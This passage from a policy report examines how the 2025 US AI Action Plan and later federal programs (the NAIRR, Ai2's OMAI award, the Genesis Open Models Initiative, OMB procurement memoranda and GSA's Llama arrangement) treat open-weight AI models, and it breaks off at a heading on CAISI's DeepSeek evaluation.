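The White House also wanted these models to be "founded on American values", a phrase that the plan's section on open models does not define. Elsewhere, the plan objected to ideological bias in models that the government buys and called for testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. But the developer of an open model cannot make its values permanent, because anyone who downloads an American model can retrain it to repeat another government's opinions, and Americans can likewise retrain Chinese models.

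The section then leaves whether and how to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer", while the government's role is to create a supportive environment. This reassured companies that feared restrictions, but it fits awkwardly with the earlier statement that "we need to ensure" America has leading open models. Interconnects attributed the scarcity of American open models mainly to companies having little business reason to release them. If that is right, leaving the decision to developers will not produce many more unless they have a stronger incentive to release them.

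### The five recommended actions

The section ends with five actions. For two of them, the White House named no lead agency and mentioned only the NAIRR, the NSF's research computing program.

| Recommended action | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Improve the financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics can get large amounts of it | NIST, OSTP and the NAIRR pilot, with industry |
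| Give researchers more access to private companies' computing, models, data and software | The NAIRR pilot, in partnership with technology companies |
| Lay the groundwork for a "lean and sustainable" NAIRR that can serve more researchers and teachers | No lead named; the NSF runs the pilot |
| Publish a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan | OSTP |
| Bring people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models | NTIA |

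The first action deals with how companies sell computing power. A laboratory that wants 1,000 AI chips often has to rent them for two or three years to get a low price, according to Interconnects. If it needs them for only three months, most of that money is wasted. The laboratory could instead buy time for immediate use at the going price in a spot market, or agree now on a price for later use in a forward market. Companies with spare capacity could sell it.

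Such a market would make short projects easier, but the laboratory would still have to pay for computing, and it would need a lot of it to train a leading model. Running at full speed, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take almost 15 months to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which was a year old when the plan came out.

Only NTIA's action is specifically about open models. The others would help researchers and start-ups whether or not they published their models. The White House did not adopt IFP's proposal for prizes or Hugging Face's proposal for reserved computing in this section of the plan.

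Even NTIA's action, which is to help businesses adopt "open-source and open-weight models", does not favor American ones. A small manufacturer could follow the agency's advice and choose Qwen, a Chinese model, because it was the best free model for the job. That choice would serve the plan's practical aims but work against its strategic one.

### What the plan could not do by itself

The Action Plan is advisory and lacks the force of law, as IAPP points out, and it does not give the White House direct authority over agencies. On the day of its release, Trump signed three executive orders that do bind agencies. They cover data center permits, exports of American AI technology, and ideological bias in models the government buys, but none is mainly about open models.

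The plan therefore left developers as free as before to publish their models' weights or withhold them. The open-model section sets no release requirement, even for projects that receive federal help. In another section, the White House recommended that federally funded researchers disclose the non-sensitive, non-proprietary datasets that AI models use in their experiments, but it did not recommend that they disclose model weights.

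The section also provides no funding. Agencies could fund some of the actions, such as NTIA's meetings or OSTP's research plan, from their existing budgets, but a much larger NAIRR would need money from Congress.

The plan also gave developers no legal protection. Google had asked that developers not be held responsible when customers misuse their models. OpenAI wanted liability protection for companies that joined a voluntary federal program, including exemption from state rules on the security of advanced models. OpenAI and Meta also wanted the government to declare that training on copyrighted work is fair use, which needs no permission from the copyright owner.

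The White House could not have granted most of this in an advisory document. OpenAI itself noted that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress. The plan does not mention copyright, though Trump said in his speech announcing it that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation. The plan does direct agencies with discretionary AI funding to consider a state's AI rules before awarding money, and it calls for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden. Both measures could ease pressure on AI companies generally. But if a state banned publishing certain weights, the plan's sentence about who decides whether to release a model would not give a developer legal grounds to overturn the ban.

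### Compared with NTIA's advice

NTIA's 2024 report is the closest earlier statement of federal policy on open weights.

| Question | NTIA, July 2024 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government restrict open weights? | Not on current evidence, but it should prepare to do so if the evidence changes | The developer decides; the section mentions no later restrictions |
| How do they help start-ups? | Start-ups can build products without depending on a competitor's API | Start-ups can use them flexibly without depending on a closed provider |
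| What about sensitive data? | Companies can run models on their own network data to defend against hackers | Businesses and governments can use data that they cannot send to a closed provider |
| How do they help research? | Academics and outside auditors can examine models directly | Open models are essential, and researchers need more computing |
| What are the dangers? | A detailed review, from weapons to sexual images, and a program to monitor them | None mentioned in the section |
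| What do they mean for rivalry with other countries? | Rivals could use American models, but those models could also spread American influence | American models could become global standards |
| What is NTIA's job? | Advise the president on risks and benefits | Help smaller businesses adopt open models |

The Action Plan and the NTIA report mostly agree on what open models are good for, and neither would have stopped a company from publishing one. Both support better access to computing and models for researchers. People who compare the Action Plan only with Order 14110 can therefore exaggerate the change. Interconnects noted that NTIA had already been far more positive than the order, though NTIA had less power to set the agenda. Other accounts understate the change. Washington Technology wrote that NTIA had told Biden that general-purpose models should have public weights, but NTIA had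 only advised against restricting them for the time being.

The motive changed more. NTIA had been asked to weigh benefits against dangers, and concluded that it lacked the evidence to say which were greater. The White House started with the goal of American dominance and supported open models as a means to it. By that reasoning, a strong Chinese open model is a reason for American companies to release more open models, while NTIA would also have treated it as evidence about marginal risk.

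The treatment of risk changed most. NTIA wanted officials to decide in advance which abilities would be dangerous enough to justify restricting a model's weights. The Action Plan's open-model section includes no such criteria, though other sections call for testing advanced models for national security risks and for better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

One can defend this arrangement. A test for help with biological weapons is useful whether a model is open or closed, and DNA screening works whichever model a criminal uses. MIT's computer science laboratory had told OSTP that neither open nor closed licensing would keep AI from determined, well-resourced adversaries. But NTIA was also concerned about amateurs, for whom a free model without safeguards could make a bigger difference. And because the plan leaves release up to the developer, it gives officials no guidance on what to do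 if their tests find a dangerous ability in a model whose weights are about to be released.

NTIA had discussed both sides of the China question: publishing models could extend American influence, but rivals could also use them. The White House kept the argument about influence and left out the one about rivals, although Chinese researchers had already built military applications on Llama, as Platformer noted. Meta's submission did not mention these applications either.

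### Reactions

Supporters of open models were pleased, and some were surprised. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote in VentureBeat's *Why open-source AI became an American national priority* that the White House had turned a highly technical topic into an urgent national concern. The Open Source Initiative pointed out that NTIA, which was to promote open models to smaller businesses, had also run the Biden-era consultation on them. It also noted bipartisan support in Congress for the NAIRR and advised its members to watch how agencies carried out the recommendations.

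The day after the release, the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected dozens of favorable statements. IBM praised the priority given to open innovation, and Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, welcomed the embrace of open-source development. Most of the other statements were about energy, data centers, skills or regulation. Meta's statement did not mention open models, although most of its March submission had been about them. The collection is publicity, so it is not evidence of how widespread support was, but it suggests that open weights were a minor part of the plan for most of the companies that praised it.

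Interconnects, whose writer had helped draft Ai2's submission, also welcomed the plan and said it supported open models for the right reasons. Its main doubt was about resources. It argued that the NAIRR gives many researchers modest amounts of computing, which is useful for experiments, but that producing a great open model requires one group to have a large share of the chips in one place. Interconnects called NTIA's task welcome and unexpected, but harder to carry out than the others. It also criticized the plan for not mentioning immigration, because the country needs foreign researchers if it wants to lead. CSET made the same criticism and noted that many respondents, including Google, had raised the subject.

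IAPP doubted whether agencies could carry out the plan, which relies heavily on NIST, an agency that had lost staff and money. IAPP was also uncertain how changes at the NSF would affect the plan. Interconnects was more hopeful about the NSF, because AI was one of the few subjects that would get more funding under the agency's proposed 2026 budget.

Those who thought the plan did too little about misuse mostly criticized it as a whole rather than its support for open models. IAPP found no guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, though many organizations had asked for them. Anthropic supported the plan's work on safety testing, but its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* also called for strict export controls and transparency standards for AI developers. Such standards would matter for open models because a developer would have to explain what it had tested before it gave up control of the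 weights. They would not settle the harder question IFP had raised of what to do about an open model that is good at hacking or biology.

A year later, the industry was still making the case for open models. In August, Microsoft (2026) posted a letter that NVIDIA also published, in nearly identical form, as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The letter compared open models to the open-source software that large technology companies and the military already use. It argued that American leadership should be judged by whether a strong open ecosystem reaches every sector, rather than by any single advanced model. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in open models because organizations that run their own models need chips.

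## Research computing, grants and export promotion

The Action Plan provided no new money for open models, so much depended on what agencies could do with existing programs. By late 2026, agencies had helped fund one family of fully open models, supported the development of another open-weight model, and kept a national computing program running, but they had delivered much less on the plan's other promises.

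### Getting computing time from the NAIRR

The idea of a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) predates Order 14110. In Trump's first term, Congress passed a law requiring NSF to set up a task force on whether such a resource was feasible, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). Biden's order then gave NSF 90 days to start a pilot, which opened in January 2024 and continued after Trump revoked the order.

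Researchers apply through the NAIRR pilot's website and pay nothing. *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a guide from UCR Research Computing, says researchers begin with a start-up project, which they use to test code, measure how fast it runs and prepare a full proposal. The pilot offers ordinary AI chips, less common ones from companies such as Cerebras and Groq, and credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot*, by NSF's Antypas (2024), lists both open models and API access to closed ones among partners' contributions.

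The NAIRR supports AI research in general and does not favor open models, but it suits researchers who work with them. A scientist studying how fine-tuning removes safeguards can download a model for free and ask the NAIRR pilot only for computing time. Other researchers train their own specialized models. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer to model how antibodies and other proteins interact, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*.

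### Its size against a frontier training run

CSET estimated in 2024 that the pilot's machines could together perform 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second, about as many as 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But most of the machines were also used for other work. In the hours set aside for AI, they could perform about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, which many projects had to share. This total is less than a tenth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B and about a thirtieth of the reporting threshold in Order 14110.

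Summit, an aging supercomputer that its operators planned to retire in October 2024, made up 87.5% of the capacity. The rest was equal to roughly 600 H100s, while Meta expected to have 350,000.

Companies have since added to the pool. In *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), Voltage Park promises one million H100 hours, equivalent to running 114 of the chips for a year. At full speed, they would perform about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than all the allocations CSET had counted. This is generous by academic standards, but only about a tenth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

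The gap between public and private computing is likely to widen. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies now dominate AI supercomputing, and projected that the leading machine in June 2030 would need two million chips and cost $200 billion if trends continued. These figures support Interconnects' view that the NAIRR is useful for experiments but cannot produce a leading open model.

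### From pilot to permanent program

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026). In September 2025, NSF had invited proposals for a permanent operations center. A year later it chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and awarded $35 million over five years (Bruch, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, 2026).

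The center will run a single website for applications, train and support users, and coordinate the agencies, universities and companies that provide the computers. Its $7 million a year pays for organization and services, so the amount of computing available will still depend on what those partners contribute.

The San Diego center puts the NAIRR pilot's users at about 900 research teams and educators, while NSF cites more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners. No law establishes the NAIRR, so a later administration could wind it down. The CREATE AI Act, which the House Science Committee approved in 2024 and members reintroduced in 2025, would establish it in law. NSF's priorities can also change quickly. Starting in April 2025, it terminated a large number of grants, including some for AI research, such as work on detecting deepfakes.

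### The award to Ai2

On August 14, 2025, three weeks after the Action Plan, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2025) announced $152 million for Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. Ai2, a non-profit, had asked the White House to fund open work.

In *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models* (Wells), Nvidia presented Ai2's open-model project as aligned with the Action Plan. The project was probably under way well before the plan existed, because NSF award numbers normally begin with the year in which NSF received the proposal, and this one begins with 24.

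The money pays for a computing cluster and the research that uses it. Ai2's *Open by design* (May 7, 2026) reported that the cluster, built from Nvidia B300 systems, was coming into operation. Four universities in Hawai'i, New Hampshire, New Mexico and Washington take part in the project.

Ai2 publishes its training data, code and methods along with the weights. By its own estimate, exploratory work takes 82% of the effort of training a model in some cases. A closed company keeps most of what it learns from that work to itself, but if Ai2 publishes what it learns, other laboratories can avoid repeating expensive experiments. This is a good argument for spending public money on fully open models rather than on models with open weights alone.

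Ai2's *NSF OMAI* lists the project's releases, which include:

- Olmo 3, a family of language models (November 2025);
- Molmo 2, which analyzes images and video (December 2025);
- SERA, a programming agent (January 2026);
- Olmo Hybrid, a language model with a new design that in some cases needs about half as much training data (March 2026).

All four came out before the cluster was running, so Ai2 presumably trained them on other machines, and it is too early to say what the new hardware will add. Some of the models are small. Olmo Hybrid has 7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter version of Molmo 2 beat its 72-billion-parameter predecessor on important benchmarks. Models of that size are good for experiments and cheap for a laboratory to run, but they do not replace the large Chinese models that start-ups use.

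### Open models in the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the administration's largest program for AI in science. Trump created it by executive order on November 24, 2025, and put the Department of Energy in charge. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) calls for a platform that combines the department's supercomputers with federal scientific data so that researchers can train models for specific scientific fields.

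The order gives open weights no role. It mostly concerns control, requiring strict vetting of users, cybersecurity standards for outside partners, and policies on licensing and trade secrets. Its "model-sharing agreements" are contracts between the Department of Energy and its partners. A department fact sheet describes a secure repository for the mission's models, shared with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons.

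Some laboratories used open models anyway. Meta reported in July 2026 that its models were part of the first Genesis projects and gave Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory as its example.

On August 7, 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) gave open models a defined role by launching the Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce open-weight models for science. The first is to be Genesis-Science-1, from the American company Arcee AI. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company finds the computing power, prepares the data and trains the model. The national laboratories supply scientific material that has passed a release review, set realistic tasks and judge the results. A task might be modernizing an old Fortran program or working out why a half-finished simulation keeps failing.

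Arcee gives the usual reasons for open weights, such as being able to keep one version of a model for years. But it concedes that an open model still needs permissions, audit logs and a sandbox (an isolated environment where it can run programs without damaging anything outside it).

The schedule is ambitious. The Department of Energy's (2026) rules for contributors gave universities and companies one week to apply to the first round and, if chosen, two more weeks to deliver their data. Arcee AI promised to release a model in the trillion-parameter class before the end of 2026 but does not appear to have done so by early December. The planned release includes the weights, a technical report and demonstration material but not the full training data, which would make Genesis-Science-1 less open than Ai2's models.

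It is also unclear how much the government is spending on it. The White House announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission in July 2026, and *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported a further $2.4 billion in tools and credits from companies including Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcements of Genesis-Science-1 mention no federal payment to Arcee. The department's main contribution seems to be data and expertise, which may help a small developer more than a modest grant would, because competitors cannot buy them.

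### Delivery of the five actions

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 of the plan's recommendations against public evidence as of August 27, 2026. It counted seven as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33. The record on the five actions for open models is similarly mixed:

| Recommended action | Position by late 2026 |
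|---|---|
| Improve the financial market for computing power | Not delivered; no federal spot or forward market exists |
| Give researchers more access to companies' computing, models, data and software | Largely delivered through the NAIRR, with 28 private contributors |
| Build a lean and sustainable NAIRR | Under way; NSF funded the operations center in September 2026 |
| Publish a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan | Apparently not published |
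| Help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models | No clear public sign of meetings led by NTIA |

The lack of a market for short-term use of computing power matters most to small developers. In August 2026 Nvidia and six financial institutions signed preliminary agreements on platforms that would let investors finance AI infrastructure built on Nvidia's products. This could help pay for more data centers, but it would not by itself create the market the White House had in mind.

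Work on the research strategy began in April 2025, before the Action Plan, with a request for public comments. In January 2026, the House Science Committee reported no further steps, and Stan wrote in August that OSTP still had to produce an AI plan. NSF and the Energy Department have made large commitments without the strategy.

NTIA's task seemed to require the fewest resources of the five, since it only involved bringing people together. The agency may have held meetings without publicizing them, but those would do little for a small manufacturer that has never heard of open models such as Nemotron or Olmo.

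The two actions that made the most progress built on the NAIRR pilot, for which NSF already had staff, partners and a plan to continue. The other three required an agency to start something new or finish a document, and the White House had set no deadline for any of them.

### Exporting American AI

Trump signed Executive Order 14320, on exporting "the American AI technology stack", the same day the Action Plan was released. Under it, the Commerce Department runs the American AI Exports Program with help from the State Department and OSTP. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, cloud services, models, security and applications for particular uses, and the government promotes the ones it selects.

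An export package can include open models, because the order covers AI models and systems without any condition on whether the weights are public. Michael Kratsios, who heads OSTP, has also made the case for open models abroad. At a 2025 meeting of Asian and Pacific ministers, he connected them to sovereignty, privacy and customization, according to the Wilson Center. The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 strengthened the sovereignty argument.

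Foreign users can already download an open model without a license, a package or a loan. The export program could add computers to run it, engineers to adapt it to a local language, and financing. American suppliers would earn their money from these rather than from the model. Selling the package would not guarantee that the American model became a standard, because a buyer could keep the American chips and replace the model with Qwen.

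Commerce had received 78 applications by late August 2026 but had not publicly named any priority packages. The Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, both federal lenders, had prepared to support the program, but the Wilson Center found no financing tied to a selected package. It is therefore impossible to say how many proposals include open models or whether officials prefer them.

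### The August 2026 strategy

The National Security Science and Technology Strategy names 15 critical technology areas, including cryptocurrency and brain-computer interfaces. One of them, AI and autonomy, has 12 subfields. As Stan reported, the document does not mention open-weight models or open-source software.

This is weaker evidence of a policy change than it looks. The subfields Stan describes, such as robotics, planning and sensor fusion, classify models by technology, not by how they are distributed. An open model that plans a robot's movements would fall under several of them. OSTP also states that its lists are not comprehensive, and the Energy Department had launched its open-models initiative earlier the same month.

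The omission is still notable because OSTP led the work on the Action Plan, in which the White House credited open models with "geostrategic value". A strategy about technology and national security was a natural place to repeat that claim and turn it into priorities for agencies. The strategy mainly covers military matters, including undersea warfare, space and cheap weapons that the Pentagon can buy in large numbers. An official seeking money for open models can cite the Action Plan in support, but not the newer strategy.

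### What American releases owe to federal action

The best-known American open models of the period came from companies. OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, on August 5, 2025, less than two weeks after the Action Plan, but it had announced in March that an open model was coming. Nvidia was already publishing its Nemotron models under Biden, for its own commercial reasons. Reflection, the start-up behind Beam, raised $2 billion from private investors in October 2025 to build open models.

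Federal programs do not seem to have contributed much to any of these. The releases on the OMAI list are Ai2's, and Arcee was the only existing partner that the Energy Department named for its open models. The government made clear that it would not block open releases, which may have reassured investors and company lawyers, but it had no restrictions on publication to lift. Competition from DeepSeek and Qwen probably had more influence than federal policy.

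American companies also disagree about whether open release is wise, and some of the strongest developers have decided against it. According to the Wilson Center, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly argued that open models are inherently unsafe, and companies led by Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in response.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, reports that American open-weight releases are voluntary and one-off, so businesses cannot plan around the next one, and many developers start with Chinese models instead. It adds that the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

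The institute, a free-market think tank, proposes that Congress grant AI companies an exemption they want from antitrust law, so that they can cooperate against security threats and the theft of their models. In return, companies that used the exemption would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once the models had passed independent risk tests. This would give companies a business reason to publish, which the Action Plan did not supply. Its effect would depend on how much they want the exemption and on who defines "capable", since a loose definition could let a company meet its obligation with a model that nobody needs.

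## How agencies buy and use open models

Federal agencies use open models themselves. The weights may be free, but before using them an agency needs computers to run them, a security authorization and, for sensitive uses, a risk review. OMB sets many of these conditions through memoranda. The Biden administration issued two in 2024, and the Trump administration replaced both in April 2025.

### From download to daily use

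If a benefits agency wants a model to summarize the letters and medical records in disability appeals, it can buy access to a closed model or run an open one.

Under OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, an agency brings together staff from purchasing, security, privacy and other offices to study the market and, as far as practicable, test the candidate models. If they test an open model, they can later deploy exactly the same files, whereas a closed model may change between the test and the contract.

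**Hosting.** Open weights are free to download, but running them costs money. At the common precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone. An Nvidia H100 chip typically has 80 gigabytes, so an agency would need at least 11 chips, which in practice means two servers with eight chips each. Storing the weights at 8 bits would let the model fit on one server, with some possible loss of quality.

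OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), the Biden-era memorandum M-24-18, advised agencies to weigh the burden of running open models in-house. Doing so can isolate a model from unsecured networks, but the agency has to supply all the computing power and energy. OMB thought this could be expensive at first and cheaper in the long run, and suggested secure cloud services as a compromise. But many agencies have only one or two large cloud providers, which limits the models they can access, as GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, explained in MeriTalk's *GSA weighs cost model for USAi platform in 2027* (2026).

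**Security authorization.** Before an agency deploys an AI system, an official must formally accept its security risks, whether the agency or a contractor runs the system. For cloud services, agencies can draw on FedRAMP, which assesses a service's security once so that many agencies can reuse the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached agencies this way in August 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, according to *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026). FedRAMP has also prioritized conversational AI services for federal workers' everyday use, according to *AI in action* (GSA, 2025).

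FedRAMP assesses cloud services, so it does not assess downloaded weights by themselves. An agency can run the weights on machines rented from an authorized cloud provider, but it still has to secure the model and the software it installs there. Security review is therefore easier with a closed service.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) requires a separate review for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The rule covers AI that an agency uses, even if the agency didn't pay for it. A recommendation to reject someone's appeal would probably count as high-impact, while a summary of letters might not if the official also reads the originals.

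For a high-impact use, the agency must test the model under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects, including on privacy and civil rights. Testing is easier with the weights, because an agency without them has to send questions to the vendor's service or ask the vendor to run the tests. The assessment can be harder, because it must summarize the model's training data, which many developers of open-weight models do not publish. A closed vendor may disclose just as little, but the agency can make disclosure a condition of the contract.

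An agency that uses a closed model can require the vendor to announce new features and to restore an earlier version if an update performs badly. If the agency uses its own copy of an open model, it decides when to change versions, and its staff have to notice when a change is necessary.

Closed models have also lost some of their disadvantage on price. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced an agreement with GSA that waives the license fee, normally $15 per user per month, and halves the price of usage. For an agency with 10,000 users, the waived fee would be $1.8 million a year. Agencies still pay for computing whether they use open or closed models.

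### The 2024 and 2025 memoranda compared

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covered how agencies use AI. M-25-22 replaced M-24-18, which covered how they buy it.

| Subject | 2024 memoranda | 2025 memoranda |
|---|---|---|
| Custom code and models, including weights | Agencies must share them and publish them as open source, with exceptions | Agencies must share them within the government, with the same exceptions, and publish them "where practicable" |
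| Dependence on one vendor | Contracts must cover portable data and models, rights to code and models, staff training and clear pricing, where relevant and practicable | Contracts must include similar protections where applicable |
| Open or proprietary products | Buyers of general-purpose generative AI must not favor a product merely because it is proprietary; an open license can count in a vendor's favor | An open license can count in a vendor's favor |
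| American-made AI | No general preference | Agencies are to maximize their use of AI developed and produced in the United States, consistent with the law |
| Uses that affect rights or safety | Two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting"; minimum safeguards due by December 1, 2024 | One "high-impact" category; minimum safeguards due by April 3, 2026; small, temporary pilots exempt |

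Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found that the new guidance resembled the old, including on reusing code and encouraging open-source development. That description fits most of the table. The words "where practicable" weaken the duty to publish, but that duty already had broad exceptions for risks to security, privacy and an agency's operations. For example, if the benefits agency fine-tuned a model on appeal files, the weights might reveal details about the people in them, and the agency could then have withheld the model under either administration.

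The preference for American AI is new and hard to apply to open models. OMB gave agencies no test for deciding where a model comes from. If an American company fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen in California and sold the result as its own product, a buyer could reasonably argue either way about whether it was "developed and produced in the United States". Other federal rules deal with Chinese models directly.

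M-25-22 also dropped several of M-24-18's requirements for vendors selling general-purpose generative AI. Under M-24-18, these vendors had to make their best efforts to filter known child sexual abuse images out of training data, and had to hand over the results of red-team tests. Agencies could accept documentation from the AI Safety Institute as part of the evidence. These were contract terms, so they would have done little for an agency that downloaded a model without a vendor.

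### "Woke AI" and the missing vendor

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on July 23, 2025, the day the White House released the Action Plan. It sets two principles for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should not slant its answers to favor a dogma. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

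OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, turned the order into contract requirements on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. They must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use;
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, known as a "card";
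- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency can also ask for the results of bias tests, the countries where training took place, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules. Where practicable, it should avoid making vendors disclose their weights. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

This system depends on having a vendor, but an agency that downloads Llama has no supplier to question and no contract to end. In a footnote, OMB exempts agencies from applying the memorandum's requirements to models they get under a "free, open-source license", but recommends that they check such models against the two principles before using them.

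Which rules apply can therefore depend more on how the agency gets the model than on which model it is. If the benefits agency pays a cloud company for access to Llama, it is probably procuring a language model, and the contract requirements apply. The cloud company may know little about how Meta trained the model, so OMB lets agencies adjust their requests for resellers. If the agency downloads the same weights and runs them itself, the exemption probably applies. The rules are less clear if the agency fine-tunes its copy, because OMB expects documentation for models that an agency develops but does not say when fine-tuning counts as development.

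Meta's license restricts some uses of Llama, so the models are not open source in the strict sense. GSA calls them open source anyway, and OMB's footnote does not define the term. An agency that read the exemption strictly could find that it excludes some of the best-known American open-weight models.

Hickok (2026) criticized M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. An agency can avoid relying on a vendor's self-evaluation by testing a downloaded model itself, if it has the staff and a sound test. It could ask a closed model the same political questions, but a later update might change the answers. OMB does not require this testing for open models, so an agency short of time may skip it.

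GSA wrote its own contract clause for AI. In August 2026, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected that a revised draft might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). They also disliked its language on unbiased AI. About a month later, GSA issued the clause as a "deviation", which changes its purchasing terms without amending the government-wide regulation. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported that some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

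### Llama, USAi and the Pentagon

On September 22, 2025, GSA (2025) announced an arrangement with Meta to support the use of Llama across the government. The arrangement is part of OneGov, a program in which GSA negotiates with technology companies on behalf of all agencies. There was nothing to negotiate with Meta because the models were already free, as Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) noted. GSA instead verified that Llama met federal requirements, a role that Washington Technology's *Meta offers agencies access to its open source AI models* (2025) also described.

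This could spare dozens of agencies from repeating the same checks, but it did not give them computers or engineers, and each still needed its own security authorization. GSA gave no figures for how many agencies were using Llama or expected to.

Agencies could already try Llama on USAi, a platform that GSA launched in August 2025 so that federal employees could compare models before buying any. It offers chat, code generation and document summaries. The first models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to FedScoop, so the platform included an open-weight family alongside closed models from the start. An agency can use USAi to test how well Llama summarizes documents, but because GSA manages the environment, the agency won't learn what it would take to run Llama on its own servers.

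Bordoloi (2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. These figures count all agencies on the platform, whether or not they use open models. GSA began charging for the service around the start of September, according to Will (2026). In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), a GSA official argued that agencies would benefit from the discounts GSA had negotiated and from letting it handle purchasing and testing.

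On March 18, 2026, NIST announced that its testing center, CAISI, would help GSA evaluate models for USAi. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes work to measure models' performance and security on tasks that federal employees do. CAISI will advise on benchmarks and hands-on tests, and the two agencies will write guidelines and checklists for others, according to GSA. The agreement covers both open and closed models, but the checklists could matter more for open ones, because an agency that downloads a model has no vendor to test it.

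Less is public about the Pentagon's use of open models. OMB's memoranda do not cover AI in national security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command. The Pentagon is also exempt from the annual inventory in which other agencies list their uses of AI, so outsiders cannot use the inventory to count military deployments of open models.

One known example is Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 that the contractor Scale AI fine-tuned on material such as military doctrine and the law of war, for use only inside controlled government systems. Scale AI introduced it after Meta made an exception to its ban on military use in November 2024 for American national security agencies and their contractors. Until then, Meta's terms had prohibited military use even though anyone could download the weights.

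### Control and its costs

GSA's main arguments for Llama were that agencies keep full control of their data and rely less on closed providers. Agencies do keep that control if they run the model on their own machines. Agencies that buy closed models have some protection too, since M-25-22 requires contracts to bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public government data without consent. But that protection depends on the vendor following the contract, whereas an agency that hosts its own model never hands the data over. The extra protection is probably worth paying for with medical or tax records, but much less so with draft press releases.

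The argument about suppliers became stronger when Anthropic shut down its models in June 2026. An agency with its own copy of Llama does not risk losing access to the model in this way. It may still depend on a cloud company, a chip supplier or the only contractor who understands the installation, but it can move the weights to a different host.

In exchange, the agency takes over work that a closed vendor would do. It has to patch the software that runs the model. If someone discovers a prompt that makes the model leak confidential records, the agency has to add a filter, fine-tune the model or wait for the developer to publish a better version, and then test the result. It also has to confirm that its files match the developer's originals, though the originals could themselves contain a backdoor.

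A large agency with sensitive data and its own engineers can reasonably take on this work. For most other agencies, paying a contractor or cloud company to run an open model is probably the better choice. The agency gives up free use of the model and some control over its data, but the vendor becomes responsible for patches and must meet the neutrality requirements. If the vendor raises its prices or performs badly, the agency can hire a competitor to run the same model.

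## Federal evaluations of Chinese open-weight models

In the Action Plan, the White House told CAISI, the testing center at NIST, to study leading Chinese models and publish the results, including how closely the models followed Communist Party positions. CAISI has since published at least five assessments, all covering open-weight models.

The right comparison depends on who is using the results. Agencies and businesses choosing a model need to compare models that cost about the same. Officials tracking the American lead need to compare the best model from each country. Security teams deciding which attacks to prepare for need to know what a new model adds to the tools attackers already have, which was NTIA's test of marginal risk.

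### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

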